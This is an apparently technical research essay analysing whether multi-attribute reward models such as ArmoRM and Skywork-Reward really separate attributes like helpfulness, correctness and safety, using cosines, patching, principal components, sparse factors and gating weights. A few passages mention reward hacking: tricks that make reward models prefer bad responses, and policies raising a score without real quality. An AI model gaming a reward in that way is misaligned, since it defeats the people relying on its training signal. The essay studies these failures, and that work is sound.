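Skywork-Reward has no attribute heads, so its attribute directions must come from contrasting pairs. In every RewardBench category, one response in each pair is better than the other, so directions built from these pairs will share a component for "better" even if the model keeps the attributes apart. The concept directions show a similar effect. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both align positively with Skywork-Reward's reward direction, at 0.26 and 0.25. Something else in the pairs, such as writing quality, probably contributes to both.

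That shared component may be presentation rather than quality. *HARVE* (2026) computes directions for tricks that lead reward models to prefer a bad response, and compares them with the reward head and with a direction for presentation style. For one kind of trick, the direction in the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model had a cosine of 0.63 with the reward head and 0.79 with the style direction, even though the bad responses were 3.5 tokens shorter on average. For another kind of trick, the cosines in an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model were 0.39 and 0.61. Both results are based on about 20 pairs.

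Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM also differ less in concept alignment than the raw scores make it appear. Nadaf added each concept's direction to the features and found that Skywork-Reward's score rose in a straight line, while ArmoRM's responded about a hundredth as much. But ArmoRM's scores are on a much smaller scale. One unit of the helpfulness direction raised Skywork-Reward's score by 0.85, which is 13 percent of its average gap on helpfulness pairs, and ArmoRM's by 0.0079, about 10 percent of its average gap. The straight lines are also weak evidence of concept alignment, because by default the library adds the direction at the final layer. Little remains there except a linear head, so the result should be a straight line whatever the concept.

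The only strong causal evidence comes from patching, in which Nadaf replaced one component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected response and recorded how the reward changed. He tested only one pair for each of three attributes. The components that contributed most to the score differed from those whose replacement changed the reward most. The mean rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block contributed most, at 5.6 points, but replacing the first block's output changed the reward by 30.3 points.

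A 30-point effect is nearly five times Skywork-Reward's average gap on such pairs. It may come less from helpfulness than from mixing the early processing of one text into another. Nadaf suggests late components matter little under patching because other parts of the model can compensate for them. Either way, the overlap between lists of contributing components does not show whether two attributes depend on the same parts of the model.

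Language models give a rough comparison for the cosines. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) measures the angles between directions for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty in attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average angle was about 64 degrees between harmlessness and helpfulness (a cosine of about 0.44), 84 between helpfulness and honesty (0.11), and 94 between harmlessness and honesty (−0.07). These cosines are mostly lower than in either reward model. Preference training may pull the attribute directions together, but the studies used different pairs and measured different parts of the models. Computing the same directions in one backbone before and after preference training would test this directly.

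### A causal test with helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) provide better causal evidence in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 single-head reward models from small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 language models, using helpfulness preference pairs, harmlessness preference pairs, or both.

The two kinds of preference produced very different models. On RewardBench pairs where the right choice is to refuse a dangerous request, the harmlessness models chose correctly 95.8 percent of the time, the helpfulness models 0.2 percent and the mixed models 41.6 percent. On pairs where the request only sounds dangerous and the right choice is to answer, the harmlessness models chose correctly 5.8 percent of the time, the helpfulness models 91.4 percent and the mixed models 63.9 percent.

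Tanwar and Atanasova then took the 10 percent of neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data. About 50 percent of the neurons in the combined helpfulness and harmlessness sets were in both, compared with 30 percent for random sets spread over the layers in the same way. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5 points.

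The neurons common to both sets mattered most in the mixed models. They made up less than 5 percent of all neurons, but switching them off lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons found in only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

A large overlap could mean that both objectives rely on one representation of quality. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the common neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model. They scored the result +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. The same neurons evidently carried conflicting information, which a single quality factor would not explain.

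The result was much weaker on helpfulness tasks, where the average was −0.04 against 0.09 for random neurons. Helpfulness and harmlessness are also an extreme case, because the training data often rewards opposite behaviour for each on the same kind of request. The experiment therefore shows that two attributes can share neurons and still be distinct, but it does not show that other pairs, such as correctness and honesty, are separable.

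### Principal components of preference data

Another way to look for separate attributes is to start from the features instead of the named heads. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, used about 550,000 preference pairs. For each pair they subtracted the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one:

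$$z_i = f(x_i, y_i^c) - f(x_i, y_i^r)$$

They then ran a principal component analysis on the differences and treated each component as a reward head, calling the result a Decomposed Reward Model. A component's sign is arbitrary, so each one has to be considered in both directions. The method needs no attribute ratings or further training. Unlike the components in the earlier analysis of correlated scores, these are directions in the feature space, not combinations of attribute heads.

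Luo and colleagues justify the method with a derivation that links Bradley–Terry training to principal components. They assume that the differences average zero, approximate the gradient of the loss for small scores, and arrive at

$$\Sigma w = \frac{2\lambda}{c}\, w$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences, $\lambda$ is a positive penalty on large weights, and $c$ comes from the approximation $1 - \sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12 + ct$. Under this equation, $w$ is a principal component, but $c$ is −1/4, so the component's variance would have to be negative, which is impossible. Assuming that the differences average to zero also removes the main signal, because Bradley–Terry training first follows the direction of the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Support for the method therefore comes from its experimental results.

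Those results suggest a strong leading factor. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model as the backbone, the first component alone scored 73.5 percent on RewardBench, against 73.3 percent for a trained single head. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model, the scores were 86.9 and 86.2 percent. Both backbones had already been trained as reward models, which would make the preference direction the one with the most variance.

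But the leading component does not contain everything. On five narrower qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour, other components often did better. With the Gemma backbone, the tenth component chose the more humorous response 96.4 percent of the time, against 69.0 for the trained head, and the more user-friendly one 79.8 percent of the time, against 50.6. Luo and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of 100 components, which inflates these figures. With only about 80 pairs per quality, the best of 100 components guessing at random, each given the better of its two signs, would reach about 65 percent. The chosen components scored well above that.

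They also combined 100 components using weights fitted to a few examples of each quality:

| Average accuracy on the five narrower qualities | Gemma 2B backbone | Llama 3 8B backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained single head | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads, uniform weights | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| 100 random heads, Gaussian weights | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

With Gemma, one set of random heads achieved 72 percent of the gain over the trained head. Much of the benefit evidently came from having many directions to choose from, whether or not they were principal components. The result is still evidence against a single factor inside the backbone, because random heads could not have helped if the features contained only one useful direction.

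Luo and colleagues also compared how much weight the fitted combinations gave each component. The weight fell mainly on the first few components for ordinary chat comparisons and on the first 50 or so for reasoning, but was spread more evenly for safety and hard chat comparisons. General quality may therefore explain most choices in ordinary conversation and fewer elsewhere, which is another reason to analyse each type of prompt separately.

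An even spread has a less interesting explanation, though. The weights depend on each component's loss:

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

An even spread of weights does not necessarily mean that many attributes matter. If every component predicts poorly, the losses are similar, and so are the weights. That could easily be true of hard chat, where the best component reached only 66.0 percent with the Gemma backbone.

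The components also differ from attributes. They are perpendicular by construction, but real qualities need not be, and the tenth component was best at both humour and user-friendliness. The fitted weights for storytelling also correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and for linguistic creativity, so the model may treat these three as much the same. The weights for scientific rigour correlated at −0.46 with those for chat. Luo and colleagues did not examine what the individual components represent.

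### Sparse factors

A sparse model looks for many factors of which only a few are active in any response, in the hope that each will have a clear meaning. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replaced the usual reward head with 1,024 factors:

$$r(x,y) = \theta(x,y)^\top \Phi, \qquad \theta \ge 0,\; \Phi \ge 0$$

Here $\theta$ measures how active each factor is in a response, and $\Phi$ gives each factor one weight for all responses. Both are random variables, so the model can represent uncertainty, and their priors favour values near zero, which tends to suppress unneeded factors. The model learns from preference pairs without attribute ratings.

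With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone and 40,000 training pairs, the model scored 72.5 percent on RewardBench, against 64.5 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On RM-Bench pairs whose rejected responses are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123, although training included no explicit correction for length. Evidently, the general quality measured by an ordinary reward model is partly length, and a sparse model can partly exclude it.

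Duan and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to describe the most heavily weighted factors. They report that seven kinds recur across five versions of the model, which differ in random seed, backbone or training data. But in their table, only four kinds appear in all five versions: shallow answers, step-by-step guidance, safety refusals and unsafe compliance. The other three, including low-quality output and a concise mathematical style, are each missing from at least one version.

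In two of the five versions, the same factor also appears under both safety refusals and unsafe compliance. That factor may respond to the topic of safety, regardless of how the response handles it. Because neither $\theta$ nor $\Phi$ can be negative, no factor can lower the reward for an unsafe answer. Sparse factors can therefore outnumber the named attributes without matching any one of them.

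Sparse autoencoders offer a similar analysis for models that already exist. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The reward then splits into one contribution per direction:

$$r \approx \sum_i a_i\, (w^\top v_i) + \text{constant}$$

where $a_i$ is how active direction $v_i$ is in the response. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds this step into a reward model, so that each score traces back to a small number of directions without any attribute ratings. *SAFER* (2025) uses an autoencoder to find directions related to safety inside an existing reward model.

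The directions these methods find do not always match the attribute of interest. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the autoencoder directions that best separate preferred from rejected answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, four of the ten most prominent directions in Gemma-2-9b-it concerned whether a statement was correct, while others concerned summarising statements or joking. A truthfulness score built from such directions would depend partly on style.

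A developer could use the same decomposition to compare the heads of a model that has several. They would compute $w_a^\top v_i$ for every head $a$ and direction $v_i$, then multiply each by how much that direction varies across ordinary responses. If the honesty and helpfulness heads gave nearly the same weight to every direction that varies, they would be duplicates. If they differed on a few directions, such as those for admitting uncertainty, the developer could write pairs of responses that differ only in those ways and check whether the two scores change by different amounts.

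## What the gating weights show and what they cannot show

ArmoRM combines its 19 attribute scores using weights that depend on the prompt. In the blog post that introduced the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain that prompts that could easily trigger unsafe responses need a large weight on safety, whereas safety is almost useless for judging help with a mathematics problem, where helpfulness should dominate. If the weights do shift in this way, that does not show that the heads measure different things, because weights can change with the prompt even when every head measures the same thing.

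### How ArmoRM sets its weights

The gating network is the second stage of ArmoRM, added after the 19 heads were fitted. The backbone reads the prompt before the response, so the features of the prompt's last token, $f(x)$, cost nothing extra to compute. The gating network takes only these features. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and outputs 19 numbers $z_i$, which a softmax turns into weights:

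$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

The softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1. The released model has a temperature $T$ of 10, so a head whose output is 1 higher than another's gets a weight only about 11 percent larger. The reward is the weighted sum of the verbosity-corrected scores $r_i'$:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

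The gate does not take the response as input, so all responses to a prompt get the same weights. For any one prompt, ArmoRM is therefore a single linear head, and the gate only changes the head from prompt to prompt.

To train the gate, Wang and colleagues froze the backbone and the heads and minimised the Bradley–Terry loss over the gating network and one scaling number, $\beta$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

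The model needs $\beta$ because the heads predict ratings between 0 and 1, so the gaps between responses are small. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.05 would mean a 51 percent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. With $\beta = 100$, the starting value, the same gap means a 99 percent chance.

The training data came from ten preference datasets with about a million pairs, a third of which came from UltraFeedback. Other datasets cover safety, code and step-by-step mathematics. The gating network has about 6.3 million parameters, about 80 times as many as the 19 heads combined, so it has ample capacity to learn differences between kinds of prompt.

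### Near-copies leave the weights undetermined

Suppose heads A and B always give the same score, while head C measures something else. Any given response then gets the same reward under weights of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) as under (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The loss is also the same, so the training data cannot determine which weights the gate learns. The split between A and B depends on the random starting values and can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. A reader might conclude from the weights that A matters on one prompt and B on another, although the two heads are interchangeable.

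Real heads are not exact copies, but they can come close. If two heads have the same standard deviation $s$ and correlate at $\rho$, moving a weight of $\delta$ from one to the other changes the reward by an amount whose standard deviation is

$$\delta\, s\, \sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* found a correlation of 0.98 between ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores. At that correlation, moving a weight of 0.4 from one to the other changes the reward by only $0.08s$, compared with $0.57s$ for two uncorrelated heads.

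Wang and colleagues knew that some attributes overlapped, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness. They kept a separate head for each because different judges had rated them under different rubrics. The LessWrong post *do reward models encode what their labels claim* examines all 19 heads and concludes that users cannot control them independently. For example, giving more weight to safety also gives more weight to honesty.

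### How one quality score can produce changing weights

The weights can also change systematically with the prompt even when there is only one underlying quality, $q$. Suppose one head's score is $q$ and another's is $0.1q$. Both heads rank every pair of responses the same way, but the first produces gaps ten times as large. Suppose also that people choose the better response 90 percent of the time on factual questions and only 60 percent of the time on matters of taste. To match these percentages, the model needs a large gap on factual questions and a small one on matters of taste. Since $\beta$ is the same for every prompt, the model can produce these gaps only by changing the weights.

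For two responses one unit of $q$ apart and $\beta = 3$, these weights give the right probabilities:

| Kind of prompt | People choose the better response | Weight on $q$ | Weight on $0.1q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 90% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Matters of taste | 60% | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The weights shift heavily from one head to the other, yet no ranking changes, because both heads are multiples of the same score.

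The gating weights may also vary because of how the preference labels were made. Half of the ten datasets also supplied attribute ratings for the heads. For UltraFeedback, the usual way to turn ratings into preferences is to choose the response with the higher overall score, or the higher average of the other four attributes. On pairs labelled this way, the gate learns to reproduce a fixed rule for combining ratings. Other datasets have different raters and rules. If the gate can distinguish the datasets by their prompts, its weights will vary with these labelling conventions, whether or not people value different qualities on different prompts.

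### Why a large weight can have little influence

A weight has to be read together with how much its head's score varies. If two independent heads have weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and standard deviations of 10 and 1, the first contributes $0.1^2 \times 10^2 = 1$ to the variance of the reward and the second contributes $0.9^2 \times 1^2 = 0.81$. The first head accounts for 55 percent of the variance, although its weight is a ninth of the second's.

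For heads that correlate, the share of the reward's variance due to head $i$ is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{g_i\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_i', R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The shares sum to 1 because the sum of $g_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i', R)$ over all heads is the variance of $R$. A share is negative if the head's score tends to fall when the total rises. The covariances should come from several responses to one prompt, since the reward is used to rank responses to the same prompt.

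ArmoRM's heads vary by different amounts even though every rating was scaled to between 0 and 1. One point on HelpSteer's five-point scale becomes 0.2, so the helpfulness ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.2 after scaling. The safety labels are either 0 or 1, so their standard deviation can be as high as 0.5. But on an ordinary question, where almost every response is safe, the safety score varies little, and even a large weight on it would have little effect on the ranking.

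The only published example of ArmoRM's weights shows how misleading a head's name can be. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give it on the model's Hugging Face page, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the page lists the three coefficients that are largest in size:

| Head | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Complexity of code | 0.199 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.109 |
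| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

Equal weights would be 0.053 each, so a head trained on ratings of computer code got nearly four times that on a question about vocabulary. The head may be substituting for a similar one, its score may hardly vary between lists of synonyms, or it may measure a property of responses that has little to do with code. Computing its share of the variance over several answers to this prompt would test the second explanation.

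Variance shares correct for scale but not for near-copies. If A and B are identical, C is independent of them and all three have variance 1, the two sets of weights from earlier give these shares:

| Weights on A, B and C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of A and B together | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 58% | 12% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 12% | 58% | 69% | 31% |

Only the combined share of A and B is stable. Each head correlates with the reward at 0.83 in either case, and A would still do so if its weight were zero. The reward may therefore still reflect honesty when the honesty head has a low weight, because another head may already include it.

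Dorka's quantile model, QRM, has a similar problem with correlated attributes. It combines its attributes with the same kind of gate, but it adds quantiles instead of single scores:

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(\tau) = \sum_m g_m\, Q_m(\tau)$$

This gives the correct distribution for the weighted sum only if the attributes' ratings always rise and fall together. For two attributes with a standard deviation of 1 and weights of 0.5, the mixed distribution also has a standard deviation of 1, but the weighted sum of independent ratings would have a standard deviation of 0.71. QRM's uncertainty estimate therefore assumes that the ratings always rise and fall together. The average is correct either way, and Dorka trained the gate on the average.

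### What non-negative weights rule out

Softmax weights are always positive, so the gate can give an attribute less weight but cannot count it against a response. If a user wants something explained to a five-year-old, complex language should lower the score. ArmoRM can at most bring the weight on complexity close to zero.

This also means the gate cannot remove a general quality factor. If every corrected score rises with overall quality, so does every weighted sum the gate can produce. To isolate what distinguishes two similar heads, a model has to subtract one from the other. For two heads that correlate at 0.98 and have equal variances, their difference accounts for only 1 percent of their total variance, and the gate cannot use it directly. So ArmoRM's weights would show no sign of a conflict between helpfulness and correctness even if people's preferences contained one.

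The verbosity penalty is the only built-in way for an attribute to count against a response. Wang and colleagues set the penalty's multiples from correlations instead of learning them from preferences, so the coefficient of −0.109 in the synonyms example does not show that the gate learned to favor short answers to such questions. The coefficient would be negative on any prompt where the heads with the most weight have positive multiples.

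### The fixed weights of the HelpSteer2 models

The alternative to a gate is to use one set of weights for every prompt. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA did this with the HelpSteer2 models. They used the three-part goodness score for training language models, but for the RewardBench results they used weights on all five attributes:

| Attribute | Llama 3 70B model | Nemotron-4 340B model |
|---|---|---|
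| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 (probable value) |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

The helpfulness weight for the 340B model is uncertain because the paper prints it as "0, 3", which makes the list one entry too long. This is most likely a misprint of "0.3".

The weights come from a search for the best values, apparently on RewardBench itself, so the benchmark accuracies are too high, though probably only slightly, since the search set only the relative sizes of five weights and RewardBench has 2,985 pairs. The positive weight on complexity and the negative weight on verbosity favour responses that use sophisticated language without being wordy. Both attributes are nearly unrelated to helpfulness in the ratings, so their non-zero weights may mean that they add information. The paper does not give the accuracy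 without them, so their contribution could be negligible.

The two sets of weights also illustrate how little can be inferred from weights on nearly identical attributes. The ratio of the helpfulness weight to the correctness weight is 0.41 in the 340B model and 0.81 in the 70B model. But if helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943, as they do in the HelpSteer2 ratings, then the 70B model's combination (0.65 × helpfulness + 0.80 × correctness) and the 340B model's (0.3 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness) correlate at more than 0.998, so the two models could combine these attributes in almost exactly the same way.

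### What ArmoRM's benchmark results say about the gate

The ArmoRM paper compares the complete system with several other models on RewardBench. The first two rows below are ArmoRM and the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. The third is a separate model from the same group that also uses the Llama-3 8B architecture, but reads both responses together and judges which is better.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older datasets (half weight) | Overall |
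|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
| Bradley–Terry backbone | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
| Pairwise preference model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 74.6 | 85.7 |

ArmoRM gained 11.7 points over its backbone on hard chat, where both responses are reasonably good, and 10.9 points on mathematics and code. It gained only 4.4 points on safety, the main example used to argue for a gate, and lost 2.5 on ordinary chat.

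Wang and colleagues take the overall gain of 5.4 points as evidence that the attribute heads and the gate work. But ArmoRM also added a verbosity correction and about a million preference pairs to train the gate. The gain in reasoning might come mostly from the mathematics and code data, which include 80,000 pairs based on step-by-step mathematics solutions. A single set of fixed weights could also have learned from those pairs.

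ArmoRM's score was among the best when the model appeared in 2024, but other models soon passed it. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* describes a 70-billion-parameter model that reached 94.1 percent after training only on HelpSteer2 data. In January 2025, RLHFlow, the project that released ArmoRM, reported 95.4 percent for a model based on decision trees.

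There seems to be no published comparison between ArmoRM's gate and equal or fixed weights, and no analysis of its weights by type of prompt. *reward-lens* leaves the gate out and averages the heads. The closest published test is in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which uses a different kind of model that represents each response as a vector, with a gate that rescales the vector's dimensions. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gate generally improved RewardBench accuracy. However, among models without the gate, those that did not normalise the vectors' length did better than those that did. Part of the gate's benefit may therefore have come from restoring information about scale that normalisation had removed, and that part would not be evidence that different prompts need different attributes.

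### The comparison that would isolate the gate

A developer could supply the missing comparison cheaply. RLHFlow released ArmoRM's training code in September 2024, and the gate trains on saved features with one GPU. The comparison needs five versions of the model, all with the same frozen heads and the same verbosity correction:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A weight of 1/19 on every head | The baseline |
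| One set of positive weights, learned from the ten preference datasets and used for every prompt | Whether learning the weights helps |
| One learned set of weights that can be negative | Whether the ban on negative weights costs accuracy |
| The released gate, with each prompt given another prompt's weights | Whether the match between prompts and weights matters |
| The released gate | The full system |

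The most informative comparison is between the released gate and the single set of positive weights. If all the heads were multiples of one quality score, any positive weights would rank the responses in the same order, and the two versions would be equally accurate. Accuracy depends only on the ranking, so a gate that only made the model more confident on some prompts would not improve it. If the gated version were clearly more accurate, that would therefore be evidence against a single factor.

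The version with swapped weights needs no training, so a developer could run it first. Swapping weights between prompts in the same category and then between categories would also show how finely the gate distinguishes prompts. If only swaps between categories lowered accuracy, one set of weights per category would probably work as well as separate weights for each prompt.

A small difference in accuracy would not be conclusive. If two versions disagree on 200 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, one would need to be right on at least 28 more of those 200 than the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. That is a difference of about 0.9 percentage points in accuracy. The developer should also use pairs from outside RewardBench, because its categories match the kinds of data that trained the gate.

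The developer could test whether the gating weights are interpretable by training the gate several times from different random starting values and comparing the results. If the rewards agree closely but the weights do not, the individual weights are not interpretable, though the combined variance shares of groups of similar heads may still be stable. If they are, a table of those shares for each type of prompt, with their spread across runs, would show whether safety counts for more on dangerous requests.

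## Whether one score can replace the several

Replacing the attribute scores with one score would spare a developer the work of collecting attribute ratings and choosing weights. How well one score would replace them depends on the use. It might identify the better of two existing responses as well as five scores do and still be a poor target for training a language model, because training could produce responses that raise the score but are poor in other ways.

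### Predicting choices with one factor and with all of them

The test for prediction needs preference pairs that played no part in training the heads. The developer runs a principal component analysis on the heads' scores for a separate set of responses, then computes every component's value for both responses in each pair. If $\Delta_m$ is the difference between responses A and B on component $m$, a logistic regression predicts which one people choose:

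$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(b_1 \Delta_1 + \sum_{m=2}^{k} b_m \Delta_m\Big)$$

The first version of the regression uses only $b_1$. The second uses all $k$ components, which together can reproduce any fixed weighting of the heads. The third fits separate weights for each type of prompt. The developer fits the weights on some prompts and compares the versions on others by accuracy and Bradley–Terry loss. If the second and third versions do no better than the first, one score is enough to predict these choices.

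The first component's share of the variance doesn't show whether one score can replace the several, because a component that varies little can still decide many choices. Suppose the differences between paired responses have a standard deviation of 3 on the first component, which has a weight of 0.5, and 0.3 on the fourth, which has a weight of 5. Each component then moves the prediction by 1.5 on a typical pair. Pairs in which one response is plainly better also make the first component look more sufficient, so the developer should look separately at pairs that are nearly equal on it. If the other components predict choices better than chance on those pairs, they contain information that the first component lacks.

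The closest published result supports using one score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the best model trained on ratings used helpfulness alone, without the other four attributes. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench, against 92.7 for the best Bradley–Terry model. Further training the helpfulness model on preference pairs raised its score to 93.7, a gain of about 20 of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs. Dropping correctness should lose little, since its ratings nearly duplicate the helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues also argue that scores from models trained on ratings are comparable across prompts, an advantage the helpfulness score keeps.

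### Choices that depend on the person asking

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaFeedback*, tested personalisation, which no HelpSteer2 attribute was designed to measure. Their benchmark contains 8,298 cases, each with a description of a user, a question and two answers. Nine human evaluators picked the answer that suited the user better and was more helpful. Tao and colleagues scored the answers with a version of QRM and reported little correlation between its five HelpSteer2 scores and the evaluators' choices. They conclude that the five attributes do not cover personalisation.

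Yet each of the five scores, used alone, picked the chosen answer in 68 to 74 percent of cases. This is consistent with the weak correlation, which was computed over all answers at once and so is lowered by differences in average score between prompts. If a score is higher for the chosen answer in 70 percent of pairs and the differences are normally distributed, its correlation with the choice is 0.46 when all prompts have the same average score. The correlation falls to 0.20 when 81 percent of the variance lies between prompts, as it does for ArmoRM's combined score.

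The more telling comparison is between QRM's single scores and its combined score:

| Score from QRM | Questions specific to the user | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 70% | 73% |
| Correctness alone | 70% | 73% |
| Coherence alone | 69% | 73% |
| Complexity alone | 68% | 70% |
| Verbosity alone | 70% | 74% |
| Combined score | 70.3% | 73.8% |

If QRM received the same descriptions of users in both tests, combining its attributes was no more accurate than using helpfulness or verbosity alone. One score would then be as good as several here, but neither did as well as GPT-4.1, which chose between the answers with the user's description in its prompt and was right on 77.2 percent of the user-specific questions. On the easiest of these, where a personalised answer competed with a more general one, GPT-4.1 was right 90.6 percent of the time and QRM's combined score 76.8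 percent. Verbosity was the best single attribute on these questions, at 84 percent, so some of QRM's success probably came from personalised answers being longer.

No fixed list of attributes can cover every quality that might matter. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that for any finite list of criteria there is some "true reward" that no weighted sum of them predicts better than a constant. The proof uses a reward uncorrelated with every criterion, such as the residual from regressing some other quality on the criteria. The theorem applies to one criterion as well as to 19, and it does not show that people's preferences resemble such a residual. Gupta and colleagues present it as an insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and their remedy is to have a language model write new criteria for each prompt. PersonaFeedback suggests why that might help, since what suits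 a particular user is hard to express as a fixed attribute.

### Training one preference head and several attribute heads together

A developer could also use several scores during training and only one afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call their version of this SMORM. It adds a preference head $w_S$ and a matrix of attribute heads $W_M$ to one backbone and minimises the sum of the two losses:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top (f_c - f_r)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_M^\top f_m - \mathbf{r}\big\|_2^2$$

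Here $f_c$ and $f_r$ are the features of a chosen and a rejected response, and $f_m$ are the features of a response with attribute ratings $\mathbf{r}$. The pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets. After training, a developer can use the preference score, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of those two.

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues combined either 40,000 preference pairs with HelpSteer2 or 400,000 pairs with UltraFeedback. Both kinds of head improved on RewardBench in all four settings:

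| Backbone and ratings | Preference head, trained alone | Preference head, trained jointly | Attribute heads, trained alone | Attribute heads, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

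With Mistral and HelpSteer2, the attribute heads' accuracy on RM-Bench also rose from 52.0 to 64.4 percent. Their gain on RewardBench came almost entirely from ordinary chat (up 22.6 points) and safety (up 29.3). Hard chat and reasoning rose by only 1.7 points each. After joint training, the preference head did better with Gemma, but the average of the attribute heads did slightly better with Mistral.

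These gains do not prove that the attributes contributed separate information, because the jointly trained models saw more data and the results for the preference heads trained alone came from an earlier study. Zhang and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Joint training raised the attribute heads' scores from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. Extra data cannot explain these gains, because the preference pairs were made from the attribute ratings. But the scores are close to the chance level of 50, so they are weak evidence about better models.

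The abstract's claim that a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter one rests on averages of 89.0 and 88.8, a negligible difference. In the same comparison, the row for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model is shifted by one column, so its average appears as its chat score and its reasoning score as its average. Another table in the paper confirms that the correct average is 92.0, not 93.7.

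The first section left open whether joint training makes each head better at its own attribute or draws all of them towards overall preference. Zhang and colleagues tested the heads on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the chosen response is concise and the rejected one detailed. When trained alone, the helpfulness and correctness heads scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one, by 0.26 and 0.32 in normalised units, but the coherence head scored it 0.28 lower. After joint training, all three scored it higher, by 0.28, 0.44 and 0.25. The heads evidently agree more after joint training. They could have moved towards overall preference, but the coherence head may instead have become more accurate. Comparing each head with held-out ratings of its own attribute, after removing the preference score from both, would separate the two explanations.

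### What the theorem about joint training guarantees

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the preference head alone did about as well in their experiments as its average with the attribute heads. For every response, the average attribute score $r_m$ and the preference score $r_s$ satisfy

$$r_m \ge c\, r_s - \varepsilon$$

The proof splits each attribute head into a multiple of the preference head and a remainder, so that the score on attribute $i$ is $\beta_i r_s$ plus the remainder's contribution. The constant $c$ is the average of the $\beta_i$. The remainders contribute at most

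$$\varepsilon = \frac{B\,\|E\|}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

where $B$ is the greatest possible length of a feature vector and $\|E\|$ is the size of the remainders. $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how the features of chosen and rejected responses differ.

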